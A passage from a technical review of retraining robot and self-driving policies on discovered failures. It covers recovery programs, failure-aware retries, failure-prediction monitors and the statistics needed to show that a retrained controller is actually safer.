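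The formula alone would keep adjusting the command even after the arm moves the right distance. If the arm always falls 3 mm short, a command of 13 mm produces the desired 10 mm, but the residual is still −3 mm, so the next target is 16 mm. A very low learning rate and a penalty on large changes to the added weights limit this drift. This also matters for safety, because an arm that overshoots could hit something.

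With the vision-language-action policy π0.5, the success rates were:

| Simulated condition | Original policy | Self-correcting policy |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Heavy payload | 44.1% | 56.8% |
| Friction that rises during the run | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| Backlash that rises during the run | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Worn gears | 33.2% | 41.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | 29.5% | 38.6% |
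| Worn gears and bearings, shoulder | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Worn gears and bearings, elbow | 55.6% | 62.3% |

Across the seven scenarios, the average success rate rose from 49.1% to 56.6%. With an older policy, π0, it rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%. Each single-scenario figure comes from 800 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Training with random or adversarial noise on the commands helped π0.5 slightly and made π0 worse on average. Subtracting the last average error from the next commands cut π0's success rate to 23.6%.

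The gains were much larger on two real Piper arms, one new and one a year old. With π0.5, average success on four tasks rose from 43% to 76% on the new arm and from 43% to 74% on the old one. The gains with π0 were similar. Each average covers 100 runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On one task, a separate, conventional program that corrects the policy's commands raised success from 48% to 56%, while the self-correcting policy reached 84%.

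The improvement was 7.5 points in simulation and more than 30 on the real arms, which suggests that RoboStress does not predict the size of a real improvement well. The tasks also differed, and the policies on the real arms commanded joint positions instead of gripper movements. Lee and colleagues found the payload model more realistic than random noise when they compared it with a real arm carrying 1 kg, but they had first adjusted the model to that arm's movements. They state that higher task success does not guarantee safety and that robots working near people need separate safety tests and safeguards.

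### A repeated cycle with recovery programs

Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, complete two rounds of finding failures and retraining. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, acts as an agent that studies the failures and writes programs to correct them:

1. The current policy attempts each task 50 or 200 times in simulation.
2. The agent groups failures that stall at the same step and follow the same pattern into a failure mode. For example, a robot with two arms may have both hands full and be unable to pick up the next object.
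3. For each failure mode, the agent writes a detector that finds the moment when the problem appears and an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it.
4. The agent writes a recovery program that completes the stalled step, using object positions stored in the simulator. The program must succeed in at least 70% of a separate set of test cases.
5. The agent creates variants of each failure, for example by moving an object or the robot's base. The recovery program runs from each variant, and only successful recoveries become training data.
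6. Fine-tuning draws equally on the original demonstrations and on the recoveries from all rounds so far. This 1:1 ratio is meant to limit catastrophic forgetting. The new policy then works without the agent, and its failures start the next round.

This follows the principle of DAgger, with the recovery program as the expert. The success rates rose in both rounds on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
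|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K (long household tasks) | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| RoboTwin (two-armed tabletop tasks) | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 79% | 88% | 91% |

On RoboTwin, the policy recovered without help from 18% of the targeted failures originally and 54% after the first round, so it had learned to correct mistakes as well as avoid them.

The second round also shows why a tester has to search again after retraining. The old detectors assigned at least 94% of the original policy's failures to the right failure mode, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's failures. After the agent revised the detectors, they were right in at least 93% of cases.

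Qi and colleagues include a control that most of the driving studies lack. For one task, picking up trash, they trained one policy on recoveries and another on a similar amount of ordinary successful demonstrations. The policy trained on recoveries succeeded in 23 of 40 test runs and the other in 14, compared with 17 before retraining. This supports targeting failures, although 40 runs of one task are a small sample. Training on recoveries written separately for every failure, without shared programs or variants, lowered success to 8 of 40. Qi and colleagues suggest that these recoveries solved similar problems in too many different ways for the policy to learn from them.

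Some tasks did not improve. The robot never managed to can meat, and its success at setting mousetraps rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 18%. All the tests were in simulation. The cycle begins with failed tasks, so it would miss a run in which the robot puts everything in the right place but hits a cupboard door on the way. To correct such runs, the agent would need a collision detector.

### Learning from a failed attempt

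*FAR*, short for failure-aware retry (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), lets the robot learn between attempts. After a failure, the objects stay where they are, the arm returns to its starting position, and the program updates the policy before the next try.

A separately trained critic estimates how promising each moment of the failed attempt was. The program looks for chunks, or short sequences of actions, after which this estimate fell most. For each bad chunk a⁻, it draws alternatives from the policy, discards those that are almost the same or very different, and takes the ones that the critic rates highest as good chunks a⁺. It then reduces

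−log σ( β·[ ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺) ] )

This is the kind of preference loss that AlignADV uses, but with the probabilities replaced by ℓ, the policy's error when it reconstructs a chunk from noise. β sets the strength of the update. The loss falls when the policy reconstructs the good chunk more accurately than the bad one, so training on it makes the good chunk more likely next time. The update takes ten training steps and a few seconds. Small random changes to the actions also help the robot try something new.

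In simulation, the robot had up to five attempts:

| Benchmarks | One attempt | Plain retries | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Retries without any learning account for about 12 of the 16 points gained in the first row and 13 of the 19 in the second. On a real arm, allowing up to three attempts raised the average success rate by 11.7 points over a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 runs. Hao and colleagues also added successful recoveries to the training data, and the policy kept improving with fewer environment resets than the other methods needed.

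A success rate over several attempts is a particularly poor measure of safety, because a robot that spills tea twice and pours it correctly the third time counts as successful. The random changes could also cause harm near people, and Hao and colleagues say exploration during recovery needs to be safer. They tested policies trained for single tasks, not large vision-language-action policies.

### Ending failed training runs early

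Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning wastes computation when a robot continues long after it has made a mistake it cannot correct. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect such failures from inconsistent actions and a lack of progress. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects them from the actions alone.

Many policies plan a chunk of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. ActProbe measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap and how large the newly planned actions are. A small neural network turns the history of these two numbers into a probability of failure. After a quarter of a run, ActProbe gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one in about 76% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The best earlier detector reached about 71%.

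Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a policy on one simulated task, handling a bottle of salad dressing. They ended runs that ActProbe predicted would fail and started new ones. The policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulator interactions. Ending these runs loses little information because the policy receives a reward only when it completes the task.

However, early failure prediction accounts for only part of the saving, because the new schedule also restarts a simulator immediately after an early success, while the standard one leaves it idle. Huang and colleagues tested immediate restarts separately, but they calculate the 2.9 figure against the standard schedule. ActProbe also has to be retrained after every policy update.

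The evidence from a real robot is much weaker. On recordings of a humanoid robot, ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 runs picking up a pear and 5 of 12 picking up a milk carton. Two other detectors did worse, but random guessing would be right in 12 of the 24 runs on average, compared with ActProbe's 11. ActProbe analysed the recordings afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether it could stop the robot in time to prevent damage.

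### Physical tests and measures of safety

Several of these studies tested real robots, but their results concern the task:

| Study | Tests on physical robots | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | More than 500 runs | Completing the task |
| Goel and colleagues | Grasping and insertion with one arm | Completing the task |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,200 runs in the main comparison | Completing the task |
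| Qi and colleagues | None | Completing the task |
| Hao and colleagues | 60 runs per method | Completing the task within three attempts |
| Huang and colleagues | 24 recorded runs | Predicting whether the task would fail |

Evidence from physical robots is strongest for forecasting the effect of changed surroundings and for correcting execution errors. Qi and colleagues ran the repeated cycle of search and retraining only in simulation, so the physical evidence for it is weakest.

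To measure safety, testers would also have to record events such as contact with a person, excessive force and broken objects, including in runs where the robot completes its task. They would need many more runs, because 100 runs without an injury cannot rule out an injury rate of 2%, which is far too high for a robot that repeats a task hundreds of times a day.

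## Measuring whether the retrained controller is safer

A retrained controller can crash less often in a test without being safer in general. It may have trained on the streets that appear in the test, adapted to one renderer's flaws, or improved only as much as it would have with any extra training. It may also have become so cautious that it hardly drives. A before-and-after comparison is convincing only if it can rule out each of these explanations.

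### What a convincing comparison needs

Test scenes should come from recordings not used in training. Two scenarios on the same street share buildings, lane markings and lighting, so Theocharous and colleagues kept all versions of a recorded street together, either in training or in testing. This prevents overlap in their open-loop test, but for their closed-loop test on NeuroNCAP, they do not state whether they trained on any of the benchmark's 14 drives. Ljungbergh and colleagues took those drives from the validation part of nuScenes, so Seyam and colleagues ruled out this overlap by building their scenes only from the training part.

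The test should also include scenarios that the old controller handled well. If testers select only scenarios in which it always crashed, its collision rate starts at 100%, and any change in its driving can only lower the rate.

To find new weaknesses, testers have to run the same search against both controllers with the same number of tries. Suppose 1,000 tries produce 30 failures of the old controller and 28 of the new one, and the new controller passes all 30 cases that the old one failed. Rerunning only those 30 cases would suggest that retraining had fixed every problem, but the full search shows that it mostly replaced one set of failures with another.

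Testing the retrained controller in a simulator that was not used for training shows whether it merely learned one renderer's peculiarities. To find out whether the failures themselves mattered, testers can give a second copy of the controller the same amount of further training on ordinary or untargeted scenes and compare the two. Hanselmann and colleagues included this equal-budget control in the KING experiment, and Qi and colleagues used one for one of their robot tasks. Testers also need to check how the controller performs in ordinary operation, and to repeat the training several times because the result depends partly on chance.

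The table applies these conditions to four studies. The controllers of Tappler and colleagues played a video game.

| Study | New source scenes | New search after retraining | Different simulator or renderer | Equal-budget control | Check on ordinary operation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, three other sets of scenes | Open loop | 3 |
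| Theocharous and colleagues | Yes in open loop, not stated for closed loop | No | Yes | No | Open loop | 1 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes, a new airport | Yes, a new tube | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Tappler and colleagues | No, same game levels | No, same tests | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |

None of the four meets all six conditions. The most useful addition would be a new search against the planners that Seyam and colleagues retrained. At the rates they report, searching for and rendering 50 new attacks would take about 100 GPU-hours per planner.

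### How many runs a claim needs

If a controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a hundred safe runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. This upper bound rises with each observed failure, to about 4.7/n for one failure in n runs and about 6.3/n for two.

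To compare two controllers, testers need the uncertainty of the difference between their failure rates p₁ and p₂. For n independent runs each, the standard error is

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. Theocharous and colleagues ran each planner 2,000 times before and after retraining. For both planners, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points if the runs are independent:

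| Planner | Before | After | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% | 1.5 points | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% | 24.5 points | 21.6 to 27.4 |

UniAD's improvement could be chance because its interval includes zero, while SparseDrive's interval does not. The calculation is approximate because the published rates are averaged over the three scenario categories rather than over all runs.

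Running both controllers on the same scenarios gives a more precise comparison than running each on a separate set. Suppose that, of 1,000 independent scenarios, the old controller alone fails 60, the new one alone fails 20, and both fail another 40. The failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, a drop of 4 points with a 95% interval of ±1.7 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 scenarios, the interval would be ±2.4 points. The paired results also identify the 20 scenarios that the old controller passed and the new one fails, which can't be found from the overall failure rates.

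### Runs that share a street

The 2,000 NeuroNCAP runs are not independent, because they repeat 20 combinations of scene and threat 100 times each. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that these 20 combinations use only 14 recorded drives. One drive appears in the stationary, frontal and side categories.

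If a planner misjudges one parked van, it will probably hit that van in most of the 100 repeats. These repeats provide much less information than 100 different streets would. A common correction divides the number of runs n by a factor that depends on m, the number of runs per group, and r, the correlation between runs in the same group:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

With 100 runs per combination, the 2,000 runs carry about as much information as 183 independent runs if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as 40 if it is 0.5. More repeats barely help, because they add no new streets to the 14 already tested.

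The right interval depends on the claim. The narrow intervals in the table apply to the benchmark's own scenarios with slightly different starting positions. A claim about new streets has to account for how much the effect of retraining varies from street to street. If s is the standard deviation of the change across k drives, the 95% interval for the average change is approximately

average change ± t·s/√k

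where t is 2.16 for 14 drives. SparseDrive's improvement of 24.5 points would become indistinguishable from zero if s exceeded about 42 points. This could happen if the planner went from always crashing to never crashing on about a quarter of the drives and did not change on the rest. The published rates by category do not rule out such a pattern. Retraining clearly helped SparseDrive on this benchmark, but the evidence that it would help to the same degree elsewhere is weaker. Publishing the collision rate for each combination would let readers calculate the wider interval.

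Xiong and colleagues tested monitors that predict collisions from a planner's outputs, using 28,025 samples from 2,439 runs. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 14 drives at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results using all the runs from each. Their better monitor scored 7.4 points higher than a simple rule on a measure of how well it ranked dangerous plans above safe ones. But the uncertainty interval ran from −0.9 to 14.4 points, so even 28,025 samples were not enough to show that the monitor was better than the rule.

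Testers should keep the final test separate from development decisions. Xiong and colleagues chose their monitor's design using part of the nuScenes training data, before looking at the validation results. If engineers instead try several versions on the final test and report the best one, part of that version's advantage is luck.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data can drive differently because their training used different random numbers. Repeating the test on one trained network doesn't measure this variation. Seyam and colleagues trained each planner three times. The standard deviation of the collision rate across training runs was 0.8 points for SparseDrive and 4.6 for DiffusionDrive.

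With only three runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. This gives 12.2% ± 2.0 for SparseDrive and 19.2% ± 11.4 for DiffusionDrive. Both intervals lie below the planners' original rates of 28.0% and 37.5%, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain either improvement. But DiffusionDrive's true average could be from 8% to 31%, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from the small number of streets.

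### Three collision rates for one planner

Published collision rates for SparseDrive before any safety retraining differ more than threefold on the same benchmark. Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%, and Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7%. Two papers that introduce new planners, *ColaVLA* (2025) and *ImagiDrive* (2025), list 93.9%.

Seyam and colleagues report NeuroNCAP scores for the separate categories instead of collision rates, but the scoring rule puts limits on the rates. Each collision costs between 1 and 5 of the 5 points available for a run. SparseDrive's average score in the stationary scenarios was 4.935, a loss of 0.065 points per run. It therefore collided in at most 6.5% of those runs. The same reasoning, combined with the overall rate, gives ranges for the other categories:

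| Source | Overall | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues | 28.0% | 1–7% | 26–51% | 32–57% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% |
| *ImagiDrive* | 93.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 90.0% |

About 70% of the gap between 28.0% and 52.7% comes from the stationary scenarios. Poor detection is an unlikely cause, because SparseDrive detected the threatening vehicle in the large majority of cases in both studies.

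A more likely cause is a safety step that some planners apply after the network has proposed a path. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without such a step:

| Planner | Overall, without the step | Overall, with it | Stationary, without the step | Stationary, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 88.6% | 68.7% | 87.8% | 34.8% |
| VAD | 92.5% | 50.7% | 96.2% | 28.7% |

The step made by far the most difference in the stationary scenarios, where the SparseDrive results also differ most. SparseDrive has a similar step, which Xiong and colleagues say assesses the collision risk of each proposed path during driving. Seyam and colleagues say they left the planner's own processing unchanged. If the other tests switched off or altered SparseDrive's step, their collision rates would have been higher.

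This explanation is an inference, and neither Seyam and colleagues nor Theocharous and colleagues discuss the conflict. Differences in the software version, the route commands or the program that turns paths into steering could also contribute. Running the same released weights with the step on and off would be an easy way to settle the question.

Until then, the 12.2% that Seyam and colleagues reached after retraining cannot be compared with the 28.2% that Theocharous and colleagues reached. Nor can the sizes of the improvements. Half of the 24.5-point gain that Theocharous and colleagues reported came from stationary scenarios. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive crashed so rarely in those scenarios that preventing every such crash would have lowered its overall rate by about two points at most. Within each study, planners can still be compared before and after retraining,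 because both versions were given the same test.

Differences in reported collision rates also affect how planners rank. *ColaVLA* gives a collision rate of 36.8% for its own planner, far better than the 93.9% it lists for SparseDrive but worse than the 28.0% that Seyam and colleagues measured for SparseDrive. The 36.8% comes from the paper's results table, while its text gives 42.5% for the same planner.

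Repeating a test with the same stated setup can change the result by more than a small improvement would. UniAD with its safety step collided in 68.7% of runs in the original benchmark paper and in 63.9% when Xiong and colleagues reran it. This 4.8-percentage-point difference is three times the improvement that Theocharous and colleagues measured for UniAD.

Scores on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive also depend on which scoring rules are used. Wang and colleagues note that the planner Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another. The first set multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while the second reports speed separately and allows more time. Researchers who test the old controller under the first set and the retrained one under the second could therefore report a gain of about eight points even if retraining had no effect.

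### What gets worse after retraining

Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting or entirely new failures. Several studies found losses alongside their gains:

| Study and controller | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Theocharous and colleagues, UniAD | Stationary collisions fell from 33.1% to 23.1% | Frontal collisions rose from 90.2% to 94.0% |
| Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive trained on Challenger-style scenes | Closed-loop collisions fell from 28.0% to 19.1% | Planned collisions in ordinary recordings rose from 0.094% to 0.135% |
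| Rempe and colleagues, rule-based planner | Collisions in altered scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4% | Collisions in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SimLingo | Success in altered scenarios rose from 55.0% to 66.0% | The score in one group of scenarios fell from 86.8 to 80.7 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, TaxiNet | The unsafe region shrank by 20% overall | Part of the unsafe region at another airport grew |

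Some of the smaller increases may be chance. Taken together, though, they show why an overall average is not enough.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a safety step that involves no retraining but shows how a correction can create a new failure. The step pushes each point of the planned path away from nearby obstacles, independently of the other points. It prevented many collisions, but in some runs it made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

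### How small a loss can cancel the gain

A small loss in ordinary driving can outweigh a large gain in emergencies, because emergencies are rare. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.03% of all situations resemble those in NeuroNCAP and that retraining lowers the collision rate in them from 28.0% to 12.2%. The share of all situations in which retraining prevents a collision is then

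0.0003 × (0.280 − 0.122) ≈ 0.000047

or about one situation in 21,000. An equally large increase in collisions during ordinary driving would cancel the whole benefit.

The usual open-loop test of ordinary driving can't detect such a small increase. The nuScenes validation set contains 6,019 moments from 150 drives. Even if the planner had no collisions and all the moments were independent, the 3/n rule would only rule out rates above about one in 2,000. Ruling out one in 21,000 would take about 63,000 independent situations without a collision. For SparseDrive, the planned collision rate on this test varied by 0.020 percentage points between the training runs of Seyam and colleagues, about four times the break-even increase of 0.0047 points. Their results are good evidence against a large loss in ordinary driving, but they can't rule out a small loss that matters.

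The closed-loop tests must also include ordinary driving, because a car that brakes too often can score well on a test that contains only emergencies. Xiong and colleagues lowered UniAD's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 63.9% to 23.7% without retraining it, by braking to a standstill whenever their monitor predicted a collision. In ordinary nuScenes recordings, however, the monitor caught 71% to 84% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision only when it was set to allow a false alarm every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues used different alarm thresholds in the two tests and do not claim that the system is ready for the road. But a retrained planner could also lower its NeuroNCAP collision rate by braking at any sign of danger.

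A controller can also improve its score by leaving the road. *VaViM and VaVAM* describes a noisy version of a driving model that scored above 4.0 out of 5 on NeuroNCAP while driving off the road. Testers therefore need to report progress, needless braking and road departures along with collisions.

### Training against altered images

The strongest warning about lost performance comes from adversarial training, a different kind of retraining that protects a network against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In *Adversarial Training Is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) found that robot controllers trained this way were prone to brief errors, persistent errors, and errors that occur only under certain conditions. Persistent errors, like the steady steering bias that Codevilla and colleagues describe, can be particularly dangerous in a closed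 loop.

Lechner and other colleagues returned to the question in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), which tested newer training methods on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods reduced the tradeoff somewhat, but the loss in ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

These results don't apply directly to retraining on staged near-crashes. Training against altered images teaches a network to give the same answer for every slightly changed version of an image, which can make it less sensitive to small differences that matter, such as a faint centreline. A near-crash scenario shows the network a new situation with its own correct response. The worst-case image training of Ma and colleagues lies between the two, and their controllers still performed well under ordinary conditions. The two studies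 by Lechner and colleagues are therefore a reason to measure ordinary performance carefully, but they don't show that retraining on failure scenarios generally does harm.

### Evidence from vehicles in service

Records from vehicles on public roads reflect real traffic, so they avoid the simulator's errors, but they rarely show which software change affected safety. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its driving software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further cases after Waymo released an update intended to fix the problem.

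This history shows why engineers need to keep watching for a failure after a repair, but it does not isolate the effect of retraining. A software update can change hand-written rules and maps as well as trained networks. The number of violations also depends on how many cars are in service, where they drive and how often they meet a school bus, so it could fall just because the school holidays have started.

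A company could isolate the effect of retraining by installing two versions that differ only in the retrained network. It would assign them at random to cars in the same area over the same period, then compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. If the old version failed in one encounter out of 1,000 and the new one in one out of 2,000, each group would need about 47,000 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company would find it hard to justify leaving the old version in service that long once it knows about the danger. It could instead run the new network in the background on all cars and record what it would have done, but this would only be an open-loop test.
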